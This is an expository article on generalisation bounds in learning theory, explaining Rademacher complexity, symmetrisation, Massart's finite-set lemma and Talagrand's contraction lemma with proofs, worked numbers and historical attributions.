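# Massart's Finite-Set Lemma and Talagrand's Contraction Lemma in Generalisation Proofs

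## Generalisation gaps and Rademacher complexity

Massart's finite-set lemma and Talagrand's contraction lemma are inequalities about random signs. They are routinely used in statistical learning theory, which studies when a model that fits a sample of data will do about as well on data outside the sample. A typical proof in the field guarantees that, with high probability, the model's error on new data exceeds its error on the training data by at most a stated amount. The proof needs a measure of how flexible a family of models is, usually the Rademacher complexity, and the two lemmas help to bound it.

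### One model, then many

A training sample S consists of n examples z₁, …, zₙ drawn independently from the same unknown distribution. An example is usually an input with its label, such as a photograph and the word "cat". A loss function scores a model's answer on an example; the zero-one loss, for instance, is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. For a fixed model, f(z) denotes the loss on example z, μ(f) the expected loss on a new example, and μ_S(f) the average loss over the training sample. The generalisation gap is μ(f) − μ_S(f). The term μ_S(f) can be computed from the sample, but μ(f) cannot, because the distribution is unknown.

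Suppose somebody picks the model before looking at the sample. Then f(z₁), …, f(zₙ) are independent numbers with mean μ(f), and μ_S(f) is simply their average, so the expected gap is zero. If the losses lie in [0,1], a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, adds that with probability at least 1 − δ

μ(f) − μ_S(f) ≤ √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the right-hand side is about 0.015. It does not depend on the model's size, design or any other property.

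The argument fails when the choice of model depends on the sample. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) gives an example in which points are distributed uniformly over a region of area 2, and the correct label is 1 inside an inner square of area 1 and 0 elsewhere. The predictor memorises the training examples, returns the stored label for those points and returns 0 everywhere else. Its training error is 0 on every sample, but its true error is 1/2 whatever the sample size, because it is wrong on the whole inner square except at the training points. The example is less contrived than it looks, since a thresholded polynomial can represent the same predictor. The training error is still an average of n numbers, but f now depends on z₁, …, zₙ, so those numbers are no longer independent draws with mean μ(f).

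Choosing the best of many models can produce a generalisation gap even if none of them memorises the data. If 1,000 models each label 100 yes-or-no examples by tossing a coin, each has a true error of 1/2, but the best of them will typically get about 66 labels right.

The standard remedy is to name a class F of candidates before seeing the data and to bound the largest gap in the class,

sup over f in F of [ μ(f) − μ_S(f) ],

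where "sup", the supremum, means the maximum, or the least upper bound if no member attains one. A bound on this quantity is a uniform convergence bound. It holds for every member of the class at once, and therefore for whichever one the training procedure happens to return. The price is that it also has to cover members that no sensible procedure would ever return.

A small class keeps the gap small, but it doesn't guarantee a good model. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives an example in arithmetic modulo 19, with three observations of an unknown function, which sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. The class of linear functions a₁x + a₀ has 361 members, including the obvious guess f(x) = x. The class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀ also has 361 members, and one of them fits all three observations too, but sends 0 to 9. Uniform convergence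 treats the two classes alike if we fix both before seeing the data. The cubic class fails that condition here because its leading terms come from the observations. If a class contains no good approximation to the truth, its training error will be high, and a bound on the gap doesn't reduce it.

### Complexity as the ability to fit noise

Let A be a set of vectors in n dimensions, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be Rademacher signs: independent random signs, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of A is

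R(A) = (1/n) · E[ sup over a in A of (σ₁a₁ + … + σₙaₙ) ],

where E averages over the 2ⁿ equally likely sign patterns. The order of operations matters: the signs come first, and then the supremum finds the vector that suits them best.

Evaluating each f in the class F on the sample S gives a vector (f(z₁), …, f(zₙ)), and F∘S denotes the set of these vectors. Its Rademacher complexity, R(F∘S), is the empirical Rademacher complexity of F, which can in principle be computed from the sample. Averaging R(F∘S) over all samples of size n gives the expected Rademacher complexity Rₙ(F), which depends on the unknown distribution.

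For functions with values +1 and −1, the random signs σᵢ can be treated as labels. The product σᵢf(zᵢ) is 1 where f agrees with the label and −1 where it doesn't, so the average of these products is 1 minus twice the error rate. The complexity is therefore 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error rate the class can reach on each random labelling, averaged over labellings. For example, if e is 30%, the complexity is 0.4.

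*Rademacher Complexity* (Sutherland, 2024) works out the two extremes. A single vector has complexity 0, because each random sign averages to zero and there is no other vector to choose. The set of all 2ⁿ sign vectors has complexity 1, because it always contains the vector that matches the random signs. Most classes of interest fall in between. For example, the two constant classifiers, "always +1" and "always −1", have complexity 1/2 on two points and about 0.08 on a hundred.

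Definitions of Rademacher complexity differ between authors, which often causes confusion over constants. The early and influential *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (Bartlett and Mendelson, 2002) puts an absolute value around the signed sum and divides by n/2 instead of n. The one-sided form, without the absolute value, is now more common. The choice rarely matters much, though it changes the constant in the contraction lemma.

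### Symmetrisation

Holding out data gives one clue to how random signs relate to the generalisation gap. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, suggest splitting the sample at random into two halves and comparing a model's average loss on each. If the examples in one half have the sign +1 and those in the other have −1, the difference between the averages is (2/n)·(σ₁f(z₁) + … + σₙf(zₙ)). The supremum of this difference over the class is, on average, about twice the Rademacher complexity. This is only a heuristic, since independent signs rarely split a sample exactly in half, but the factor 2 is correct.

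The rigorous version is the symmetrisation inequality:

E[ sup over f in F of (μ(f) − μ_S(f)) ] ≤ 2Rₙ(F).

The proof begins with an imaginary second sample S′ = (z′₁, …, z′ₙ), often called a ghost sample, from the same distribution. Since f does not depend on S′, the unknown μ(f) equals the expected value of μ_S′(f). Substitute that, and move the expectation over S′ outside the supremum. This can only increase the result, because a supremum that sees the particular S′ can exploit its accidents, while one that sees only the average over S′ cannot. So the left-hand side is at most

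E[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σᵢ (f(z′ᵢ) − f(zᵢ)) ].

Swapping zᵢ and z′ᵢ for some index i changes the sign of the i-th term of the sum but not the expectation, because the two are independent and have the same distribution. The expectation also stays the same under any collection of swaps, and therefore also if a fair coin decides each swap. Multiplying each term by its own Rademacher sign σᵢ thus leaves the expectation exactly unchanged.

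The last step separates the two samples. The supremum of a sum is at most the sum of the suprema, so the bound splits into one supremum containing σᵢf(z′ᵢ) and another containing −σᵢf(zᵢ). Because −σᵢ has the same distribution as σᵢ, each supremum has expected value Rₙ(F), and their sum has expected value 2Rₙ(F).

Two of these steps are inequalities, but they lose little. Running the argument in reverse shows that the expected largest absolute gap is at least half the complexity (in its absolute form) of the centred class, obtained by subtracting from each f its mean μ(f). The forward argument shows that the same gap is at most twice that complexity. Symmetrising the centred class therefore overestimates the expected worst gap by a factor of at most four. If a bound is loose by much more than that, the rest of the looseness comes from the estimate of the complexity or from bounding the gap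 over the whole class when training reaches only part of it.

### From an average to a guarantee

Symmetrisation controls the average over samples, while a practitioner has one sample. McDiarmid's inequality closes the distance. Let g be a function of n independent variables such that changing the i-th variable alone changes g by at most cᵢ. Then with probability at least 1 − δ

g ≤ E[g] + √( ½ (c₁² + … + cₙ²) ln(1/δ) ).

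The proof handles the variables one at a time. With the first i − 1 variables fixed and the later ones averaged out, the function depends only on the i-th variable and moves within an interval of length at most cᵢ. By Hoeffding's lemma, which bounds the exponential moments of a variable confined to an interval, the i-th variable contributes a factor of at most exp(λ²cᵢ²/8), for any λ. Multiplying the n factors and choosing the best λ gives the result.

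Apply this to the largest gap in the class. If losses lie in [0,1], replacing one training example moves every μ_S(f) by at most 1/n, and so moves the largest gap by at most 1/n. The sum of squares is n · (1/n²) = 1/n. Together with symmetrisation this gives the basic generalisation theorem: with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

μ(f) ≤ μ_S(f) + 2Rₙ(F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term is the same as in the bound for a single fixed model. Choosing a model after seeing the data adds only 2Rₙ(F) to the bound.

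A second version replaces Rₙ(F) by the complexity on the actual sample:

μ(f) ≤ μ_S(f) + 2R(F∘S) + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

*Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension*, a chapter of the textbook *Foundations of Machine Learning* by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, derives the factor of 3 by applying McDiarmid's inequality twice, once to the gap and once to the empirical complexity, which also changes by at most 1/n when one example changes. Each application may fail with probability δ/2. The gap contributes one square-root term and the complexity contributes two, because it appears in the bound with a factor of 2. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.01, using the empirical complexity instead of the expected one raises the final term from 0.015 to about 0.049. For losses in an interval [a,b], the square-root terms grow by a factor of b − a, so the constants look different in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's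 book, which assumes that the loss lies between −c and c.

The theorem needs independent examples from one distribution, a bounded loss, and a class chosen in advance. The supremum over the class must also be measurable, meaning that it has a well-defined probability distribution, a condition textbooks tend to leave in a footnote or omit. Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025) had to state it in full in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* because they wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Their version covers countable classes, as well as classes with a continuous parameter if the loss varies continuously with the parameter and a countable set of parameter values comes arbitrarily close to all the others. Ordinary neural networks with a continuous loss meet these requirements, so they are rarely restrictive in practice.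 The proof uses the absolute form and bounds the gap in both directions.

### What remains to bound

Three elementary properties of R(A) make it convenient to work with.

- **Monotonicity.** If A is a subset of B, then R(A) ≤ R(B), because the supremum over B has more vectors to choose from.
- **Scaling.** Multiplying every vector in A by a constant c multiplies the complexity by |c|. A negative c only flips the signs, and flipped signs have the same distribution.
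- **Translation.** Adding the same vector v to every member of A leaves R(A) unchanged, because the extra term σ₁v₁ + … + σₙvₙ averages to zero. (In the absolute form this can fail, and Bartlett and Mendelson's version allows for an extra term of order 1/√n.)

There is also a rule for sums of sets, which matters most for models with several parts.

Scaling and translation are enough to handle the zero-one loss. Let h be a classifier with values ±1 and y the correct label, also ±1. The loss is (1 − y·h(x))/2. Translation removes the constant 1/2, the factor −y doesn't change the distribution of the random signs, and scaling takes out the remaining 1/2. The losses therefore have half the complexity of the classifiers, which cancels the factor of 2 in the theorem when the bound is written in terms of the classifiers' complexity. If the class contains every possible classifier and the n inputs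 are all different, the complexity of the classifiers is 1. The theorem then bounds the gap by 1 plus a small term, which is vacuous because the loss lies between 0 and 1. But the gap does reach 1 if no single point has positive probability, because the class contains a classifier that is right on every training point and wrong everywhere else. The memorising predictor is in the same class and has a smaller gap, 1/2.

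In general, the theorem requires the complexity of the loss class, the set of functions z ↦ loss of h on z as h ranges over the models. Usually, though, we know something only about the models themselves, such as how many there are or how large their weights can be. Computing the complexity directly is rarely practical. Bartlett and Mendelson show that a single sample and a single draw of the signs give a good estimate with high probability, but computing that estimate requires finding the function in the class that best fits the signs, which is a hard optimisation problem for many interesting classes. Proofs therefore use upper bounds. Talagrand's contraction lemma bounds the complexity of the loss class by the complexity of the models' raw outputs, multiplied by a factor that measures how steeply the loss can change. Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of a finite set of vectors using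 their number and the length of the longest one. It also applies to infinite classes of yes-or-no classifiers, because such a class produces at most 2ⁿ different vectors on n points.

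## Massart's lemma: statement, proof and assumptions

If A consists of N vectors in n dimensions, and none of them is longer than r, then by Massart's lemma

R(A) ≤ r√(2 ln N) / n.

Length means Euclidean length, √(a₁² + … + aₙ²). The bound grows with the number of vectors, N, only as √(log N), so squaring N multiplies the bound by about 1.4.

Suppose again that 1,000 models label 100 yes-or-no examples by tossing coins. Each model's answers form a vector of 100 entries, each +1 or −1, so its length is 10. The lemma bounds the complexity by 0.372, so on average the best of the 1,000 agrees with random labels on at most 68.6 of the 100 examples, and the typical figure is about 66. With a million models this bound rises only to 76.3.

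The lemma is named after the French statistician Pascal Massart, who proved it as Lemma 5.2 in an appendix to *Some Applications of Concentration Inequalities to Statistics* (2000). He called the appendix's inequalities "more or less classical and well known". The paper is about model selection, the choice between classes of models of different sizes. A larger class tends to fit the training sample better merely because it is larger, so the statistician adds a penalty to each class's training error and picks the class with the smallest total. The penalty must be at least about as large as the worst generalisation gap the class is likely to produce. Symmetrisation turns that gap into a signed sum, which the lemma bounds. Massart used this approach to recover and refine the penalties of Vladimir Vapnik's structural risk minimisation, an earlier method for model selection.

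### The proof

Kakade and Tewari (2008) write out the proof in short steps in their lecture notes, *Massart's Finite Class Lemma and Growth Function*. For each vector a in A, let Z_a be the signed sum σ₁a₁ + … + σₙaₙ. Let M be the largest of these N sums and μ its expected value. Since R(A) = μ/n, the goal is to show that μ ≤ r√(2 ln N).

The maximum is awkward to average because it depends on all the vectors at once. Exponentials help, because the largest of several exponentials is often not much smaller than their sum, and sums are easy to average. The proof therefore introduces a positive number λ, whose value it leaves open until the end, and starts with Jensen's inequality:

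exp(λμ) ≤ E[exp(λM)].

The exponential function is convex, so the average of its values is at least its value at the average. The two sides are nearly equal when M hardly changes between sign patterns. For the set of all 2ⁿ sign vectors, M is always n, so the two sides are equal. In general, this step discards the variation of M around its mean.

Next, the proof replaces the maximum by a sum:

E[exp(λM)] ≤ Σ_a E[exp(λZ_a)].

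The number exp(λM) is the largest of the N positive numbers exp(λZ_a), so it is at most their sum. The sum is close to the maximum if, for a typical sign pattern, one term is much larger than the others. If many vectors are similar, the sum far exceeds the maximum because it includes many nearly equal terms. After this step the proof does not use the vectors' positions relative to each other.

The third step is an equality. The exponential of a sum is a product, and because the signs are independent, the expected product is the product of the expected values. Each factor averages exp(λaᵢ) and exp(−λaᵢ), which gives the hyperbolic cosine:

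E[exp(λZ_a)] = cosh(λa₁) · … · cosh(λaₙ).

The next step uses the inequality cosh(x) ≤ exp(x²/2). It holds because the coefficients of x²ᵏ in the two power series are 1/(2k)! and 1/(2ᵏk!), and the first is never larger. The two sides almost agree for small x, but at x = 3 they are about 10 and 90. The right side is the average of exp(xg) for a Gaussian variable g with mean 0 and variance 1, so the step in effect replaces each random sign with a Gaussian variable, without using the fact that a sign can never exceed 1.

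The loss from bounding cosh(x) by exp(x²/2) depends on the size of x = λaᵢ. At the λ the proof finally chooses, λaᵢ is 0.37 for the coin-tossing models, and x²/2 exceeds log cosh(x) by only about 2%. The loss becomes serious when N is close to 2ⁿ, or when a few coordinates account for most of a vector's length. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* gets the same bound on each factor from Hoeffding's lemma, since σᵢaᵢ lies in an interval of length 2|aᵢ|.

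Multiplying the n factors gives exp(λ²‖a‖²/2), where ‖a‖ is the length of a. This is at most exp(λ²r²/2), with equality when all the vectors have the same length, as sign vectors do. Otherwise, the bound treats every vector as if it were as long as the longest. For example, with one vector of length 10 and 999 vectors of length 1, the lemma bounds μ by about 37, whereas handling the long vector separately gives a bound below 9.

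Altogether exp(λμ) ≤ N · exp(λ²r²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives

μ ≤ (ln N)/λ + λr²/2.

This bound holds for every positive λ, so we can choose the λ that minimises it. The first term falls as λ grows and the second rises, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at λ = √(2 ln N)/r. Each term then equals r√(ln N / 2), so the bound is r√(2 ln N). Dividing by n completes the proof.

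The bound is loosest for a set of N almost identical vectors. A single vector has complexity zero, so the complexity of this set is close to zero and almost the whole bound is slack. The first half of the bound, (ln N)/λ, is slack from replacing the maximum by a sum, which counts N vectors where there is practically one. The other half is slack from Jensen's inequality, because M varies with the signs about as much as a single Z_a does.

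The loss is much smaller for the set of all 2ⁿ sign vectors, where the bound is 1.18 and the true complexity is 1. About 0.08 of the excess comes from replacing the maximum with a sum and 0.10 from the inequality for cosh. If we pick N sign vectors at random, with N large but ln N small compared with n, the combined loss becomes negligible relative to the bound, so the constant √2 cannot be improved in general.

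### What the lemma assumes

The set of vectors must be finite, though an infinite class of models may still produce only finitely many vectors. The signs must be independent. The proof uses this once, to turn the expected value of a product into a product of expected values. The vectors must also be fixed before the signs are drawn.

In learning theory the vectors come from a training sample, so the last condition means that the sample stays fixed while the proof averages over signs. *Error Analysis of Deep Learning* (2026) therefore states the lemma for the empirical complexity, as a bound that holds for any sample. Averaging over samples then bounds the expected complexity. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) proceeds in this order, first bounding the complexity on an arbitrary sample and then noting that none of the steps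 depended on which sample it was.

The lemma assumes nothing about the distribution of the examples, which need not be independent. Their independence matters in symmetrisation, before the lemma is applied. The vectors can depend on each other in any way, because the expectation of a sum is always the sum of the expectations. The loss can also be unbounded. A very large loss in the sample makes r large and the bound loose, but the bound still holds.

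To bound the absolute form of the complexity, we add the negative of every vector to the set. The largest signed sum over the enlarged set equals the largest absolute value of a signed sum over the original set, so the bound becomes r√(2 ln(2N))/n. For the coin-tossing models, this raises the bound from 0.372 to 0.390.

### Measuring length from the centre

Suppose a set of models predicts house prices, and on every house all the predictions lie close to 300,000. The vectors are very long, and the lemma's bound is correspondingly large, although the models barely differ. The centred version of the lemma removes this defect:

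R(A) ≤ max over a in A of ‖a − ā‖ · √(2 ln N) / n,

where ā is the mean of the N vectors. Since translation doesn't change the one-sided complexity, we can subtract ā from every vector and apply the original lemma to the shifted set. The absolute form has no such version. A single vector is its own mean, so the centred bound would be zero, whereas the absolute value of its signed sum has a positive average unless the vector is zero.

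The argument works for any fixed vector, not only the mean, and the best choice is the centre of the smallest ball that contains the set. For losses between 0 and 1, the vector with every entry equal to 1/2 is a convenient choice. Subtracting it reduces the maximum possible length from √n to √n/2, which halves the bound. Subtracting the mean need not give this improvement. If 999 models make almost no errors and one model is wrong on every example, the mean is close to the zero vector, and the bad model's loss vector is still nearly √n away from it.

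Centring also fixes the worst case above, where the N vectors are almost identical. It doesn't help when the vectors form two tight clusters that are far apart, because no single centre is close to both, and the bound still depends on the total number of vectors.

### Infinite classes

Most classes of models are infinite, since their parameters vary continuously. But two models with the same outputs on all n examples produce the same vector, which counts only once in the lemma. For classifiers with values ±1, every vector has length √n, so if the class produces N different vectors on the sample, its empirical complexity is at most √(2 ln N / n).

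Threshold classifiers on a line are a simple example. Each one labels points +1 to the right of some threshold t and −1 to the left. There are infinitely many choices of t, but they give only n + 1 different labellings of n distinct points, because the labelling depends only on how many points lie to the left of t. With 1,000 points, Massart's bound is 0.118.

The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of labellings that a class produces on any n points. It never exceeds 2ⁿ, but putting 2ⁿ into the lemma gives a bound of 1.18, which is useless because the quantity being bounded cannot exceed 1. The bound is informative only if the class misses most of the possible labellings, and we can use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension to determine when it does. A class shatters a set of points if it produces every possible labelling of them, and its VC dimension d is the size of the largest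 set that it shatters.

Classifiers that answer +1 inside an interval and −1 outside it have VC dimension 2. They can label any two distinct points in all four ways, but they cannot label three distinct points, in order, +1, −1, +1. Classifiers with a straight-line boundary in the plane have VC dimension 3, and those with a flat boundary in k dimensions have VC dimension k + 1. The VC dimension equals the number of parameters in these examples, but not in general. The class of sine curves sin(ωt) has one parameter, ω, yet it can shatter arbitrarily large sets if we label each point by whether it lies above or below the curve.

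The Sauer–Shelah lemma shows that a class of VC dimension d produces at most C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d) labellings on n points, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of n. Norbert Sauer and Saharon Shelah published it independently in 1972, and Vapnik and Chervonenkis had obtained it slightly earlier.

*Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves the lemma by induction. The proof deletes the last point. Each labelling of the other n − 1 points extends to the last point in either one way or both, so the total number of labellings is the number on n − 1 points plus the number of those that extend both ways. The labellings on n − 1 points have VC dimension at most d. Those that extend both ways have VC dimension at most d − 1, because if they shatter some set of points, the original class shatters that set together with the deleted point. Applying the lemma to both collections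 and adding the bounds with the rule C(n−1,i) + C(n−1,i−1) = C(n,i) gives the claim.

For n ≥ d the sum is at most (en/d)ᵈ, so the number of labellings grows only like a power of n. Inserting this into Massart's lemma gives

R(F∘S) ≤ √( 2d ln(en/d) / n ).

With d = 10 and 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is 0.126. It exceeds 1, and is therefore vacuous, when n is less than about 5.4d. If the VC dimension is infinite, the growth function is 2ⁿ for every n and this argument gives no useful bound.

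The ratio d/n in the bound is unavoidable. *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* proves that for any learning algorithm and any class with d > 1, there is a distribution on which the algorithm's error exceeds the lowest error in the class by more than √(d/(320n)), with probability at least 1/64. The logarithm arises because the proof counts labellings without regard to how similar they are. For example, two thresholds in neighbouring gaps between points disagree on a single point, so on 1,000 points their label vectors have length about 32 and lie only 2 apart, yet the bound counts them as fully separate. Chaining, which groups nearby vectors at successively finer scales, removes the logarithm.

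Even without chaining, the VC dimension is often a poor way to count labellings. Massart objected to basing penalties on it because it is generally very hard to compute and, where it can be computed, the resulting bound on the number of labellings is too pessimistic. He preferred a penalty based on the number of labellings that the class produces on the actual sample. The logarithm of that number stays close to its average with high probability. He used the lemma a second time in a theorem that measures error by squared distance from the true probability of each label. There, the complexity term in the error bound shrinks from the order of √(H/n) to the order of H/n, where H is the expected logarithm of the number of labellings on the sample.

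### Counting decisions in branch-and-cut

Counting behaviours on the sample also works for models whose outputs are not yes or no. *Generalization Guarantees for Learning Branch-and-Cut Policies in Integer Programming* (Cheng and Basu, 2025) studies programs that solve optimisation problems in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as vehicle routing or production planning. The standard method, branch-and-cut, explores a tree of simpler problems. At each step the solver must choose, for example, which variable to split on or which extra constraint ("cut") to add, and it usually scores every option and picks the one with the highest score. One cut-selection rule in the solver SCIP, for instance, scores a cut by a weighted sum of four features.

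Engineers can learn the weights from a sample of n problems. The loss of a set of weights on a problem might be the size of the tree, and lies between 0 and some maximum H. The weights vary continuously, so the class is infinite, but a small change in them usually alters none of the solver's choices and so leaves the loss unchanged. The space of weights therefore splits into regions on which the vector of n losses is constant. N is at most the number of regions.

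To count the regions, Cheng and Basu note that each choice depends on which of two scores is higher, that is, on the sign of their difference. For a weighted sum the difference is linear in the weights. For many neural networks it is piecewise polynomial, which takes an extra step. A known theorem limits the number of sign patterns that K polynomials of degree at most β in W variables can produce to 2(2eKβ/W)ᵂ, provided that K ≥ W. So ln N grows only in proportion to W ln K. For a weighted sum and one type of decision, the resulting bound on the complexity of the costs is

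H · √( (2/n) · (1 + W ln Q + W ln(eρ/W)) ).

Here W is the number of weights, ρ is the largest number of options at any step, and Q is the number of distinct situation-option pairs the solver encounters across the sample. With 4 weights, 100 options, ten million pairs and 10,000 training problems, the bound is about 0.13H.

The proof uses the centred lemma but bounds every entry of the centred vectors by H, which also bounds the uncentred entries, so centring does not improve the result. Subtracting H/2 from every cost instead would halve the bound.

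Q depends on the problems actually in the sample, which is an advantage over worst-case counting. Cheng and Basu also derive a bound from the pseudo-dimension, the analogue of the VC dimension for real-valued functions. For a weighted sum, the leading term of that bound contains M ln ρ in place of ln Q, where M is the maximum number of rounds the solver may run. They describe a family of problems with v variables, each 0 or 1, in which splitting on any variable immediately proves that no solution exists. The solver then meets only about v pairs per problem, so ln Q is about ln(nv) for n training problems, while the worst-case term is M ln v. With v = 100, n = 10,000 and M = 1,000, ln Q is about 14 and M ln v is about 4,600.

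## Talagrand's contraction lemma: statement, proof and assumptions

The usual losses for training classifiers and regression models change continuously with the model's output, unlike the costs in branch-and-cut. A class with continuous parameters therefore typically produces infinitely many loss vectors, so Massart's lemma does not apply directly. Talagrand's contraction lemma covers such classes.

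A function φ on the real line is L-Lipschitz if |φ(s) − φ(t)| ≤ L|s − t| for all s and t, so no straight line between two points of its graph is steeper than L. Let φ₁, …, φₙ be L-Lipschitz, and let φ(A) be the set of vectors (φ₁(a₁), …, φₙ(aₙ)) for a in A. The one-sided form of the lemma is

R(φ(A)) ≤ L · R(A).

In learning theory, aᵢ is usually the model's output, or score, on the i-th input, and φᵢ turns that score into a loss. The left side is then the complexity of the loss class. The lemma's name comes from the case L = 1, since a 1-Lipschitz function, or contraction, never moves two points further apart.

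Hsu (2020), in *Rademacher process*, calls the contraction property "highly non-obvious". Contractions cannot increase the distance between two vectors, but they can change the vectors' directions, and the complexity depends on how well the vectors line up with random signs. If the complexity is defined with absolute values, applying contractions can double it.

### The proof

It is enough to prove the case L = 1, since the general case follows by applying it to φᵢ/L and scaling. The proof removes the functions one coordinate at a time. Fix the signs σ₂, …, σₙ, and let S(a) stand for σ₂φ₂(a₂) + … + σₙφₙ(aₙ). The first sign is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so averaging over it gives

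½ sup over a of [φ₁(a₁) + S(a)] + ½ sup over b of [−φ₁(b₁) + S(b)].

The two suprema choose their vectors independently, so a single supremum over pairs can replace them:

½ sup over a, b of [φ₁(a₁) − φ₁(b₁) + S(a) + S(b)].

Because φ₁ is 1-Lipschitz, this is at most

½ sup over a, b of [|a₁ − b₁| + S(a) + S(b)].

The absolute value can now go. Exchanging a and b leaves S(a) + S(b) unchanged and reverses the sign of a₁ − b₁, so for any pair with a₁ < b₁ the exchanged pair gives the same value with a positive difference. The supremum is therefore the same with a₁ − b₁ in place of |a₁ − b₁|. Splitting it into two suprema again gives the average over σ₁ of

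sup over a of [σ₁a₁ + S(a)].

This is the original expression with a₁ in place of φ₁(a₁). Averaging over the other signs completes the first round. The second round replaces φ₂(a₂) with a₂ in the same way, with σ₁a₁ now part of S(a). The argument still applies because it holds for any function S of the vector. After n rounds, every φᵢ(aᵢ) has been replaced by aᵢ.

Hsu points out that dropping the absolute value is an exact equality, so the only inequality is the Lipschitz step, where |a₁ − b₁| replaces φ₁(a₁) − φ₁(b₁). This step is exact if φ₁ is a straight line of slope 1 or −1, and very loose if φ₁ is nearly flat between a₁ and b₁. For example, suppose that φᵢ(t) = max(0, 1 − t) for every i, and that all models give every training example a score above 1. All the loss vectors are then zero, and so is the complexity of the loss class, but the lemma's bound is still R(A).

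The proof uses only one property of the signs, that each is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever the others are. *Capacity of Neural Networks (2)*, a short blog post on the lemma, notes that the inequality therefore also holds for any independent symmetric variables, including Gaussians, since we can fix their magnitudes first and leave only the signs random. Sonoda and colleagues did not include the lemma in their computer-checked Lean proof and listed contraction inequalities as a future extension.

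### The absolute form

The original result is Theorem 4.12 of Michel Ledoux and Michel Talagrand's book *Probability in Banach Spaces* (1991). Banach spaces are vector spaces, often of infinite dimension, with a notion of length, and the length of a random sum in such a space is itself a supremum of absolute values. The theorem accordingly uses the absolute form. Write R_abs(A) for the complexity with an absolute value around the signed sum. If every φᵢ is L-Lipschitz and φᵢ(0) = 0 for every i, then

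R_abs(φ(A)) ≤ 2L · R_abs(A).

The theorem in the book is more general because it compares averages of any convex increasing function of the two suprema. Its proof takes a lot of case analysis, which Hsu leaves out of the course notes, and Hsu says a simplification would be welcome. For the plain average, the one-sided lemma gives the inequality in a few lines.

Add the zero vector to A and call the result A′. Because φᵢ(0) = 0, the set φ(A′) also contains the zero vector. For any sign pattern, the largest signed sum over φ(A′) is therefore at least zero, and so is the largest negated sum. The largest absolute value over φ(A) is the larger of two numbers, each of which is at most one of these suprema, so it is at most their sum. The two suprema have the same expected value, because flipping all the signs does not change their distribution. Hence

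R_abs(φ(A)) ≤ 2R(φ(A′)) ≤ 2L · R(A′) ≤ 2L · R_abs(A).

The last step holds because including the zero vector does not change a supremum of absolute values. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Comparison inequality for Rademacher processes* derives the factor 2 in essentially the same way, by splitting |x| into the positive parts of x and −x and applying a comparison theorem for convex functions to each.

The condition φᵢ(0) = 0 is necessary in the absolute-value form. Let A contain only the zero vector, and let every φᵢ be constantly 1, which makes it L-Lipschitz for any L. Then R_abs(A) = 0, but φ(A) contains only the vector (1, …, 1), so R_abs(φ(A)) is the expected value of |σ₁ + … + σₙ|/n, which is positive. For n = 100 it is about 0.08. In the one-sided form both sides are zero, because each σᵢ has mean zero.

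Many losses violate the condition φᵢ(0) = 0. The standard fix is to apply the theorem to φᵢ(t) − φᵢ(0) and add a term for the shift. Hsu shows that this term is the expected absolute value of (1/n) · Σᵢ σᵢφᵢ(0). If |φᵢ(0)| ≤ c for every i, the term is at most c/√n, which is 0.01 when c = 1 and n = 10,000.

The factor 2 is also necessary. Maurer (2016) remarks on this in *A vector-contraction inequality for Rademacher complexities* without giving an example, but two vectors in two dimensions are enough to prove it. Let A = {(1, 1), (−1, −1)}, φ₁(t) = t and φ₂(t) = |t|. Both functions are 1-Lipschitz and vanish at zero. The absolute signed sum is |σ₁ + σ₂| for both vectors in A. This is 2 when the signs agree and 0 when they differ, so its average is 1 and R_abs(A) = 1/2. Applying the functions gives φ(A) = {(1, 1), (−1, 1)}. The first vector has an absolute signed sum of 2 when the signs agree,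 and the second does when they differ. So R_abs(φ(A)) = 1, which is twice R_abs(A).

The doubling occurs because the vectors in A are negatives of each other. The absolute value inside the supremum is the same for both, so A in effect contains only one vector. Taking the absolute value of the second coordinate leaves two distinct vectors that are not negatives of each other. In the one-sided form, R(A) and R(φ(A)) are both 1/2, so the lemma holds with equality.

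### How learning theory dropped the absolute value

Maurer traces the change to the early 2000s, when work by Vladimir Koltchinskii and Dmitry Panchenko, and by Bartlett and Mendelson, made Rademacher averages popular in machine learning. Interest in contraction inequalities grew, and researchers realised that most of the new applications did not need the absolute value. A generalisation bound usually only has to show that the loss on new data is not much higher than the training loss. A two-sided guarantee does not need the absolute value either. We can apply the one-sided theorem to the class and to the negatives of its members, which have the same complexity, and allow each application a failure probability of δ/2.

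Meir and Zhang (2003), in *Generalization Error Bounds for Bayesian Mixture Algorithms*, gave the short proof that most courses now teach. They defined complexity without the absolute value, and noted that this version is never larger than the absolute one and equals it if the class contains the negative of each of its members. Their lemma takes two families of functions, gᵢ and hᵢ, on the same parameter set. If each gᵢ changes by no more than hᵢ does between any two parameter values, the expected supremum of the signed sum of the gᵢ is no larger than that of the hᵢ. The proof is by induction, with an arbitrary extra function of the parameters inside the supremum, which plays the role of S above. Meir and Zhang pointed out that their result improves on Ledoux and Talagrand's by a factor of 2 and does not need φᵢ(0) = 0.

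Sources differ on whom they credit for the modern form. Textbooks often name the lemma after Talagrand alone, although the 1991 theorem is joint work with Ledoux and has a different constant. *Capacity of Neural Networks (2)* attributes the version without the factor 2 to the 2012 textbook by Mohri, Rostamizadeh and Talwalkar, although Meir and Zhang's paper appeared nine years earlier.

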